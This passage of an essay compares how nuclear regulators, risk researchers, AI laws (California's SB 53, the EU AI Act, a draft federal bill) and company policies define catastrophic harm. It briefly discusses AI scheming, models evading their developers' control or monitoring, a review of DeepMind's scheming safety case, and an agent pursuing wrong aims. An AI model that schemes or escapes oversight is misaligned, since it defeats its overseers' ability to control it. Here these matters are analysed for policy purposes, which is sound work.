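| Meteorites | Every 100,000 years | Every million years |
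| 100 reactors | Every 100,000 years | Every million years |

According to the summary from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reactor accidents would also be no larger than other accidents and often much smaller. But the comparison counted only early deaths. It left out the fatal cancers that radiation can cause decades later, which the study estimated separately. This omission favoured reactors over fires and air crashes.

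The study put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five either way. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that this was a great understatement, although it could not say whether the estimates were too high or too low. One difficulty was that a single cause can disable several safety systems. If two pumps each fail one time in 1,000, they fail together one time in a million if they are independent, but one time in 1,000 if the same flood always stops both. Where the team lacked data, it could take the geometric mean of the two figures, here about 1 in 32,000. The true figure could be far from this compromise in either direction.

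The NRC disavowed the summary in January 1979 because of severe criticism. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC, calls this a public humiliation. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later restored the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator errors as important sources of risk.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is a rate of about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the study's estimate. The comparison is rough because the team examined only two American reactors, but the method came closer to the actual rate than its harshest critics might have expected.

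In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that compare nuclear power with the risks people already face. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby, and should be no more dangerous to society than other practical ways of generating electricity. The NRC turned this into two numerical objectives:

- For someone living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the average American's risk from all other accidents. With an accident risk of about 5 in 10,000 a year, the limit is 5 in 10 million.
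- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. With a cancer risk of about 2 in 1,000 a year, the limit is 2 in a million.

These objectives limit the average risk to each person, so they allow the same individual risk beside a city as in a desert. An F-N curve would distinguish the two sites, because the same accident would kill many more people near the city.

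### Why people rank technologies differently

Many people remained much more worried about reactors than about cars, regardless of the estimates. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr made one of the first attempts to explain such differences. He estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as skiing, hunting and using electricity, and compared them with each activity's benefits, measured by what people spent on it or earned from it. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

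Starr assumed that people accept the risks they currently face, but they may not know about a risk or may have no affordable way to avoid it. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, and their spouses in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies for risk, benefit and nine other qualities. These qualities included whether people choose the risk, control it, understand it and dread it.

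The participants thought most of the activities should be safer, which contradicts Starr's assumption. But they applied a double standard much like the one he described, tolerating more risk from voluntary and familiar activities. The nine qualities fell into two main groups. One concerned dread and the likelihood that an accident would be fatal, and the other concerned how new and poorly understood a risk was. Nuclear power scored near the extreme on both.

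Slovic later published rankings of the 30 items in *Perception of Risk* (1987). League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a group of risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, while League members ranked them 22nd. The experts' rankings closely followed yearly deaths. League members expected nuclear power to cause fewer deaths in an average year than any other item, so they were not simply overestimating its usual toll. Many were thinking of a disastrous year, in which they expected tens of thousands of deaths.

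These findings explain differences between technologies better than differences between people. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that qualities such as dread and novelty explain only about a fifth of the variation in how risky people think something is. Averaging answers across people, as Slovic's group often did, makes the pattern look much stronger.

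One interpretation is that the public is mistaken and regulators should follow the death counts. Dread can lead people to choose the greater danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more of them died on the roads over the following year. They wanted to be safe, so choosing to drive was a mistake by their own standards.

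Another interpretation is that people care about consent, control and fairness as well as the number of deaths. HSE describes two cases that fit this interpretation. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. Although the historical risk from such activities was low, the public supported new controls in a consultation, and the government introduced licences for companies that provide them. Gas in the home killed only about one person in 1.5 million a year, yet it continued to cause concern, partly because some landlords endangered their tenants to save the cost of a safety check. Those tenants have a complaint that a skier who chooses a much greater risk does not.

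Only some of the qualities in Slovic's list are moral reasons, though. Consent and fairness matter even when everyone knows the probabilities. Unfamiliarity matters mainly because estimates for a new technology may be wrong, so it should matter less as evidence builds up. Vivid images of an accident are no reason to think it more likely.

HSE's own limits take fairness into account as well as deaths. Whatever the benefits, it generally considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 unacceptable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Below those limits, operators have to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The limit for imposed risks is thus ten times stricter, a much smaller difference than the factor of 1,000 that Starr found.

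### Very bad and very unlikely

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. On this view, people sometimes have to take very unlikely accidents seriously. Price, a philosopher, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and focus on present risks.

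Price argues that wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be far worse than wrongly investigating one. Emergency departments admit many people who turn out to be healthy for the same reason, because missing one heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. He concludes that people who want to set the risk aside carry the heavier burden of proof. He does not claim that AI will cause extinction, and he thinks governments should deal with present and future risks together.

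Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven, as a warning about official estimates. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

Price uses the risk of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from AI that might threaten humanity. The equivalent of a flight is unclear, since the limit could apply to a year, a model or the whole technology. The limit is also lenient by his own principle. If it fell in proportion to the number of deaths, going from an airliner with 200 people to all 8 billion people would lower it to 1 in 400 trillion.

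Probabilities that small raise a further problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg analyse in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its reasoning contains a serious mistake. If it does, suppose the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The overall probability is then:

- (0.999 × 1 in a billion) + (0.001 × 1 in 10,000) ≈ 1 in 10 million

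That is about 100 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the reasoning is wrong. Independent checks would reduce that chance, but a more precise calculation would hardly help.

The opposite danger is that a terrible enough story could justify almost anything. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely Pascal thinks the promise is, the mugger can offer a larger reward. Someone could exploit Price's principle in the same way by inventing ever larger disasters. Price partly guards against this by telling people to listen to experts with relevant knowledge, which the mugger lacks. But experts disagree about AI, and Price's principle does not settle how much precaution is appropriate once experts have taken a risk seriously.

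### Risk limits for AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions. Koessler and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a given harm, as HSE's criterion does. Under a capability threshold, a developer has to add safeguards once its model can do a specified thing, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but a capable model may cause little harm if dangerous people cannot use it or society has good defences.

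They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would exceed it, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work for attacks like Release:

- Risk threshold: a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 50 or more people.
- Attempts: there is a 1 in 10 chance each year that a group tries.
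- Success without the model: 1 in 1,000.
- Success with the model: 1 in 100.

The model adds a risk of 0.1 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 9 in 10,000, nine times the limit. The capability threshold would be reached when the model raises the chance of success to 2 in 1,000. Above that, the developer would need safeguards. If these stopped nine out of ten groups from getting any help, the added risk would fall to 0.9 in 10,000, just under the limit.

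Without a record of attempts, all the inputs are guesses. If the chance of an attempt were 1 in 100 a year, the model would meet the limit without safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main weakness of risk thresholds, so they want thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Information is also divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose low estimates, although outside assessors could make that harder.

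People can disagree about what counts as "added" risk. A company could compare its model with a world without AI or with one where competitors already offer similar models. The second comparison makes each new model seem to add almost no risk, and if every company used it, their combined risk could keep rising. The time period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months fits the business year but could miss harm from a weapon that takes several years to develop.

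In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, cover a wider range of harms, including large-scale discrimination, manipulation and economic disruption. They recommend comparing each model with a suitable base case and leaving a margin of safety below the intolerable level. They aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds and prefer to err on the side of caution when data is limited.

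A margin of safety works best when people know roughly how wrong an estimate could be. Engineers who know a beam's strength to within 10% can design it to carry twice the expected load. But if the plausible chance of a disaster runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, a limit with a tenfold margin may still fall in the middle of that range. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. There is also no agreement on what to count when measuring discrimination or the loss of social trust.

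Some AI risks are easier to measure than others. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of experts who discussed how to sort AI systems by expected harm, and single out cyberattacks as a promising place to start. Companies and governments already have systems for reporting attacks, and minor harms from AI will probably appear before major ones. Records of these incidents could improve estimates of common attacks, but would help little in estimating the risk of a rare one that disabled a whole country's power grid. For harms that nobody can quantify, Caputo and colleagues suggest tiers based on scenarios, with the full disaster at the top and partial versions of it below. These tiers would depend heavily on which scenarios the assessors imagined.

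They also point out that society bears the combined risk from all AI companies. If ten developers each kept within a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, their total risk could still reach 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE's criterion has the same problem when there are many separate sites.

AI also differs from older technologies in who sets the limit on risk. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, developers must show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors check them repeatedly. AI relies mainly on companies' own rules and voluntary commitments.

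An agency with the same powers over AI would not have the same evidence. If 3,000 patients take a new medicine and none has a particular reaction, the rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000, by the rule of thumb used earlier. By the same rule, it would take 15,000 plant-years without a major accident to show that chemical plants meet HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. We can learn almost nothing from three years without an AI catastrophe about whether AI meets a limit of this kind, especially if developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

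Nuclear and aviation regulators also set limits far too low to confirm by waiting for accidents. They can do this because engineers have failure records for valves, pumps and engines, and understand how one failure leads to another. Koessler and colleagues note that understanding of why AI systems fail is still poor. An AI regulator could copy the form of a nuclear safety goal, but would have no comparable component failure rates to check whether a developer had met it.

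## How AI laws and company policies define catastrophic harm

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in law by the size of the harm and by what an AI model does to cause it. Unlike nuclear regulators, who set numerical limits on the probability of a reactor disaster, these states set none for an AI disaster. The European Union mostly sorts AI systems by use, and AI companies have their own definitions. An attack like Release, which kills 60 people with the help of AI, can therefore be catastrophic in California, a "serious incident" in Europe and too small to count as catastrophic under a company's policy.

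### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a catastrophic risk has to meet four conditions:

- Likelihood: the risk is "foreseeable and material".
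- Contribution: the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- Size: a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.
- Conduct: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

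Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so 51 serious injuries meet the threshold but 50 deaths alone do not. As on the American military's scale, there is no higher level for human extinction.

The conduct condition excludes some very large harms. If hackers used a frontier model to attack a stock exchange and destroyed $5 billion of property, the damage would be five times the threshold, but the attack wouldn't qualify if they directed the model at every step. It might qualify if they gave the model one instruction and left it alone. Expert-level help with some weapons, such as nerve gas, counts even when people stay in charge. An attack that killed 60 people would therefore be catastrophic if a frontier model gave the attackers expert-level help with nerve gas, but not if it helped them plan a bombing with ordinary explosives.

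Risks are exempt if they come from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from the federal government's lawful activity, or from a model combined with other software when the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. A developer that identifies such a risk does not have to stop work. Each violation of these requirements carries a penalty of at most $1 million.

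SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for some of the incidents that developers must report to the state. A single injury is enough if a frontier model outside anyone's control caused it. Crash, with its three deaths, is far too small to count as catastrophic, but if such a model had caused it, the developer would have to report it within 15 days. SB 53 wouldn't apply if a fault in ordinary software had caused it.

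### How the definition changed in two months

The July 2025 version of the bill was broader in most respects, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month shows (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

| | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm above $1 billion | "Damage to rights in money or property" | "Damage to, or loss of, property" |
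| What counts as one event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model carries one out without meaningful human oversight |
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Always reportable | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |

Only the change in the number of people made the law stricter. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that legislators had narrowed the bill to address concerns from opponents, including technology trade groups.

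The removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" matters for crimes that consist of many small acts. If a model acting on its own stole $20 million from each of 100 companies in one campaign, the total would be $2 billion. That would clearly have been enough under the July version. Under the final law, somebody would have to persuade a court that the 100 thefts were one incident.

### Whether locked money is lost property

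On the earlier assumptions, the two million customers in Lockout lost about $110 million in total, roughly a ninth of California's $1 billion threshold. But if the balances themselves count as lost property while nobody can access them, the total would pass the threshold with an average balance of just over $500.

There are some reasons to read the law that way. SB 53 covers intangible property, and a bank balance is intangible property because it is a debt the bank owes the customer. The law also requires courts to interpret it liberally. Legislators expressly excluded falls in the value of shares, which would have been unnecessary if they had meant only physical damage.

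The reasons against seem stronger. A customer in Lockout still owns her claim on the bank but cannot use it for five days. SB 53 does not mention loss of use, which insurance contracts commonly name when they cover it. Legislators also dropped the July wording, "damage to rights in money", which describes a blocked account much better than the final text. They may have dropped it for reasons unrelated to bank outages, since the committee's September analysis mentions only a general narrowing of definitions.

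On this narrower reading, some of the costs of an outage could still count. If attackers corrupt the bank's records, the cost of rebuilding them is damage to property. If thieves empty accounts and the bank refunds its customers, the bank's loss is permanent. With two million customers, these costs would have to average more than $500 per customer to reach the threshold. TSB's redress after its 2018 failure averaged only about £16 for each customer who lost access.

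Lockout would also have to meet the conduct condition. A botched software update would not, however much it cost.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower test than California's "foreseeable and material risk". The governor then negotiated an amendment and signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's amended text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's definition almost word for word, including the treatment of property and shares.

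Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. The three invented cases therefore get the same grades in all three states, and the laws differ mostly in what developers have to do:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
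| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The Illinois deadline comes from a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates final passage. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as a new obligation for large developers that has no equivalent in the other two states. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, so a developer could pass with a high level of risk if it had described and managed that risk as its own framework required.

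Federal proposals use similar numbers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a House draft with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. All current American bills set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### The European Union's classes

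The EU's AI Act (2024) bans a few uses of AI, imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses and leaves most others with few obligations or none. The high-risk class includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It also includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The possible harms range from someone being refused a mortgage because of a bad credit score to hospital patients dying because of a fault in the control of a power grid.

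The shared class determines which precautions a developer must take, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It doesn't mean the harms are equal, and neither does a shared level in FIPS 199, the American security standard. Sorting by use can have odd results. Software used to refuse a single customer a loan is on the list, but software that runs a bank's payment system probably isn't, although only the payment software could cause Lockout.

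Severity matters more once something has gone wrong. An incident is "serious" under the AI Act if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

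One death is enough, so Crash would be a serious incident if an AI system caused it. Lockout is harder to classify. A bank's systems can count as critical infrastructure, but the disruption is reversible. Whether five days without money is "serious harm to property" is as uncertain as it is in California. The word "indirectly" could decide the matter, because if just one customer became seriously ill after going without medicine, the outage would qualify. (The bank would have to report it under the EU's financial rules in any case.)

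*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can't easily apply these definitions. They have no measurable threshold for deciding when harm to health is serious. To use the criterion on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what would infringe each one and work out how an infringement would show up in its data.

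The AI Act treats the most capable general-purpose models separately, because nobody can know all their uses in advance. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer then has to assess "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk of significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which can spread at scale, and does not specify a number of deaths.

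A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; loss of control; and large-scale manipulation. The American state laws don't cover manipulation unless it amounts to a listed crime such as extortion. Developers who sign the Code define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, so two companies could judge the same risk differently.

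### The draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had privately shown a draft bill to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents proposals from a policy framework the company published earlier that year, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Under the draft, the government could block a model if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The draft does not list chemical weapons, such as nerve gas, which the three state laws cover.

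Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a draft bill under which independent evaluators would periodically assess developers and their models and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk. To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend it. No federal agency could halt a model on its own authority.

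The numbers match SB 53's, but the consequence is much heavier because a court could take a company's main product off the market. To offset this, the draft requires the danger to be imminent, which could make it hard for a court to act in time. A model might give someone the missing step for a weapon months before an attack, when nobody could show that one was imminent.

The June framework was broader, with four categories of catastrophic risk, including AI that speeds up the development of AI (Quartz, 2026). News reports about the draft mention only the other three. Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that federal law should override state law only in a "surgical" way. The draft would replace state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, which are the main parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

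Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. РБК-Украина's *Смерть 50 человек или миллиард убытков*, a Ukrainian news report based on one by Politico, says sceptics object that developers would pay their own evaluators, although the draft forbids tying payment to the result. They also say the thresholds ignore current problems such as hacking by AI agents. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill as an early draft and one of several competing proposals.

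The cases come out like this, assuming that AI played a part in each:

| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act | Draft federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout | Probably not catastrophic, because customers keep their property | Probably not a serious incident, unless someone's health suffers seriously | Too small, unless locked balances count as damage |
| Crash | Not catastrophic, but reportable if a frontier model outside human control caused it | Serious incident | Too small |
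| Release | Catastrophic if a frontier model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Serious incident | Grounds to halt the model if the weapon was biological and the risk imminent |

### What AI companies count as severe

Company thresholds tend to be much higher than those in the laws. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave almost the same figures as examples of catastrophe. It also required the devastation to be "directly caused by an AI model", as quoted in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). Anthropic has since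 rewritten the policy, and the current version relies on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help create novel biological weapons.

Google DeepMind has avoided using a number to define severe harm. In a 2025 paper, it described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and added that society should decide which harms are severe.

None of the three cases would count as severe under OpenAI's policy. Release is too small by a factor of at least 30. Causing $200 billion of damage would take about 1,800 outages like Lockout, at $110 million each. A higher threshold may be reasonable for a company, because its response can include holding back a model or paying for much stronger security, while SB 53 mostly requires documents. But a company also loses money when it holds back a model, so it has a reason to prefer a threshold that its models rarely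 reach. SB 53 limits a company's freedom to choose its threshold a little, because the required documents must address catastrophic risk as the law defines it, even if the company's own policy defines it differently.

DeepMind doesn't put a number on severe harm, and this caused a problem for outside reviewers. In 2025 the company published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by "scheming", which means secretly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review* reports that six people examined the argument for about a day a week over three months. They found that the safety case never defined severe harm, and concluded that nobody could review a claim of safety without knowing what it was supposed to rule out.

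The reviewers therefore supplied a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the choice was based on earlier literature. It had consequences for the review, because DeepMind had claimed that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers offered two counterexamples:

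- The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which disabled 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- An error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

Under the reviewers' definition, CrowdStrike is a counterexample to DeepMind's claim, but Knight Capital isn't, because its loss was less than half their threshold. Under a threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars, neither would be a counterexample. The argument about how much stealth an AI system needs to be dangerous therefore depended partly on the threshold, which DeepMind had never chosen.

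### Ten incidents and eight criteria

A definition can be precise and still miss the incidents that people care about. Gomez and colleagues tested this by designing a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need international attention, and then applying it to ten documented incidents and variations on them. The procedure has eight criteria:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. The incident is within scope, which may exclude military uses.
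3. Some events lead to immediate escalation, even before anyone is hurt: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or loss of control.
4. Incidents that share a root cause are assessed together.
5. The harm belongs to a recognised category and reaches "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two of five levels.
6. Containing it requires several countries to work together.
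7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. A near miss has exposed a weakness that other systems share.

The results were:

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored cyber-espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; poisoning of model data involving several AI agents |
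| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an autonomous agent that pursued the wrong aims |
| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting; a credible warning that nobody passed on |

The procedure worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, and less well for deepfakes and chatbots. In the deepfake case, an image generator produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual images an hour at its peak. Gomez and colleagues would put a single image at level 2 or 3, too low to escalate, but all the images together at level 4 or 5. The case qualified for escalation only because the procedure's fourth criterion groups related incidents. SB 53 has no such rule, and its threshold applies to a "single incident".

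The higher grade for the whole stream is less well supported than it looks. Gomez and colleagues also report that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any one category when they used the scale's numerical descriptions, because those descriptions don't cover distress or loss of dignity. Both cases scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores, so somebody still had to judge how bad the total was after the incidents were grouped.

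The test has other limits. Gomez and colleagues designed the procedure they were testing and chose the ten incidents themselves. They also didn't run hundreds of trivial incidents through it to see how often it raises false alarms. The test is good evidence that rules about single incidents can miss accumulated harm, but it can't show how often they do.

Some harms have no beginning or end, so they can't be treated as incidents. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them would presumably have had these symptoms anyway, and nobody can tell from one conversation whether the chatbot made them worse. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate and escalating when it rises abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud losses. This would detect a new version of a chatbot that harms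 more people than the last one, but not a chatbot that has harmed people at the same rate since its release, because that harm would already be part of its normal rate.

Gomez and colleagues also criticise laws that generally require incident reports only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, a developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the theft until somebody dies or is injured, although the theft may be the last chance to prevent the harm. The main exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Large developers must also assess catastrophic risks before releasing a model.

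### The case for a fixed number

Legislators have good reasons to prefer a rule that applies a numerical threshold to single incidents. Adding up all the harm from one model would make the category too broad to be useful. If ChatGPT has about 700 million weekly users and contributed to a serious injury for one in ten million of them, the total would be 70 people. Almost any popular AI product would then count as catastrophic, and so might other common products, such as ladders. Counting only harms with a common cause avoids some of this problem, but disputes about what the common cause was can be hard to settle.

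A fixed number also leaves companies and officials less to argue about. After an attack that kills 60 people, a developer can't claim that the harm was too small to count under SB 53, as it could if the law referred only to "severe" harm. Similarly, when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definition of a frontier developer, it has to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a company can apply before it starts training a model.

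SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is less clear before an incident than after one, because the law doesn't give a number for likelihood. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is 200 times the threshold of 50 people, but the developer has to decide for itself whether such a small chance is "material", and two honest companies with the same estimate could disagree.

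Kasirzadeh evaluates safety policies as measuring instruments. A policy is reliable if different assessors get the same result, and valid if the result reflects what they meant to measure. A fixed threshold helps with reliability, but she argues that the numbers in company policies lack a rigorous justification, which makes it hard to define and measure catastrophe dependably. She adds that a policy that examines one model at a time can miss several models that are each below the threshold but exceed it together, and that the phrase "directly caused" excludes harm that results from long chains of causes.

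She was criticizing Anthropic's first policy, but her point also applies to SB 53. The bill's casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50 in about two months while its damage threshold stayed at $1 billion, and it is hard to imagine a discovery about AI that would justify changing only one. A defender could reply that every legal threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Nobody can prove that people become fit to vote at 18, for example, but a fixed age works better than testing everyone.

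That reply is fairly convincing when falling on the wrong side of the threshold has only minor consequences. If California had chosen a threshold of 40 or 80 people, developers would have written much the same documents. The reply is less convincing for the draft federal bill, under which the same number would help decide whether a court could shut down a model that millions of people use.

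## Whether AI risks count as catastrophic

The argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk has three premises:

1. AI could cause a harm that reaches a stated threshold.
2. The probability of that harm is too high to ignore.
3. AI would make a real difference, so the harm would be less likely or less severe without it.

Deciding whether AI risks count as catastrophic requires first setting a threshold. If one death is enough, as on the American military's scale, hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. A threshold of 50 deaths includes attacks like Release. Serious disagreement starts at around a million deaths and is greatest over extinction.

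### Whether AI could kill millions of people

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that people mostly describe the risk of extinction from AI in vague terms. Chin instead traces the steps from a hazard to an event and then to its consequences, which lets critics say which step they doubt. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin does the same for other risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

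*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, picks biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. A biological attack could certainly be catastrophic, because natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people. It is more doubtful that AI would enable someone to carry one out. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. As of September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that an AI model had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon.

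These obstacles make an attack less likely but not impossible, and the first premise requires only that an attack be possible. The premise is therefore fairly secure at a threshold of a million deaths.

Extinction needs a longer argument. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne reduce it to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must reject at least one. The philosophers sort the possible reasons into four "survival stories":

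- Technical obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People stop the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the chance of destruction is about 66%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is 0.01%. People can use the argument to find where they disagree, but they have to supply the numbers themselves.

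### What 272 experts estimated

The most detailed attempt to estimate such probabilities is the survey by Saeri and colleagues. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other participants' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran between September and November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

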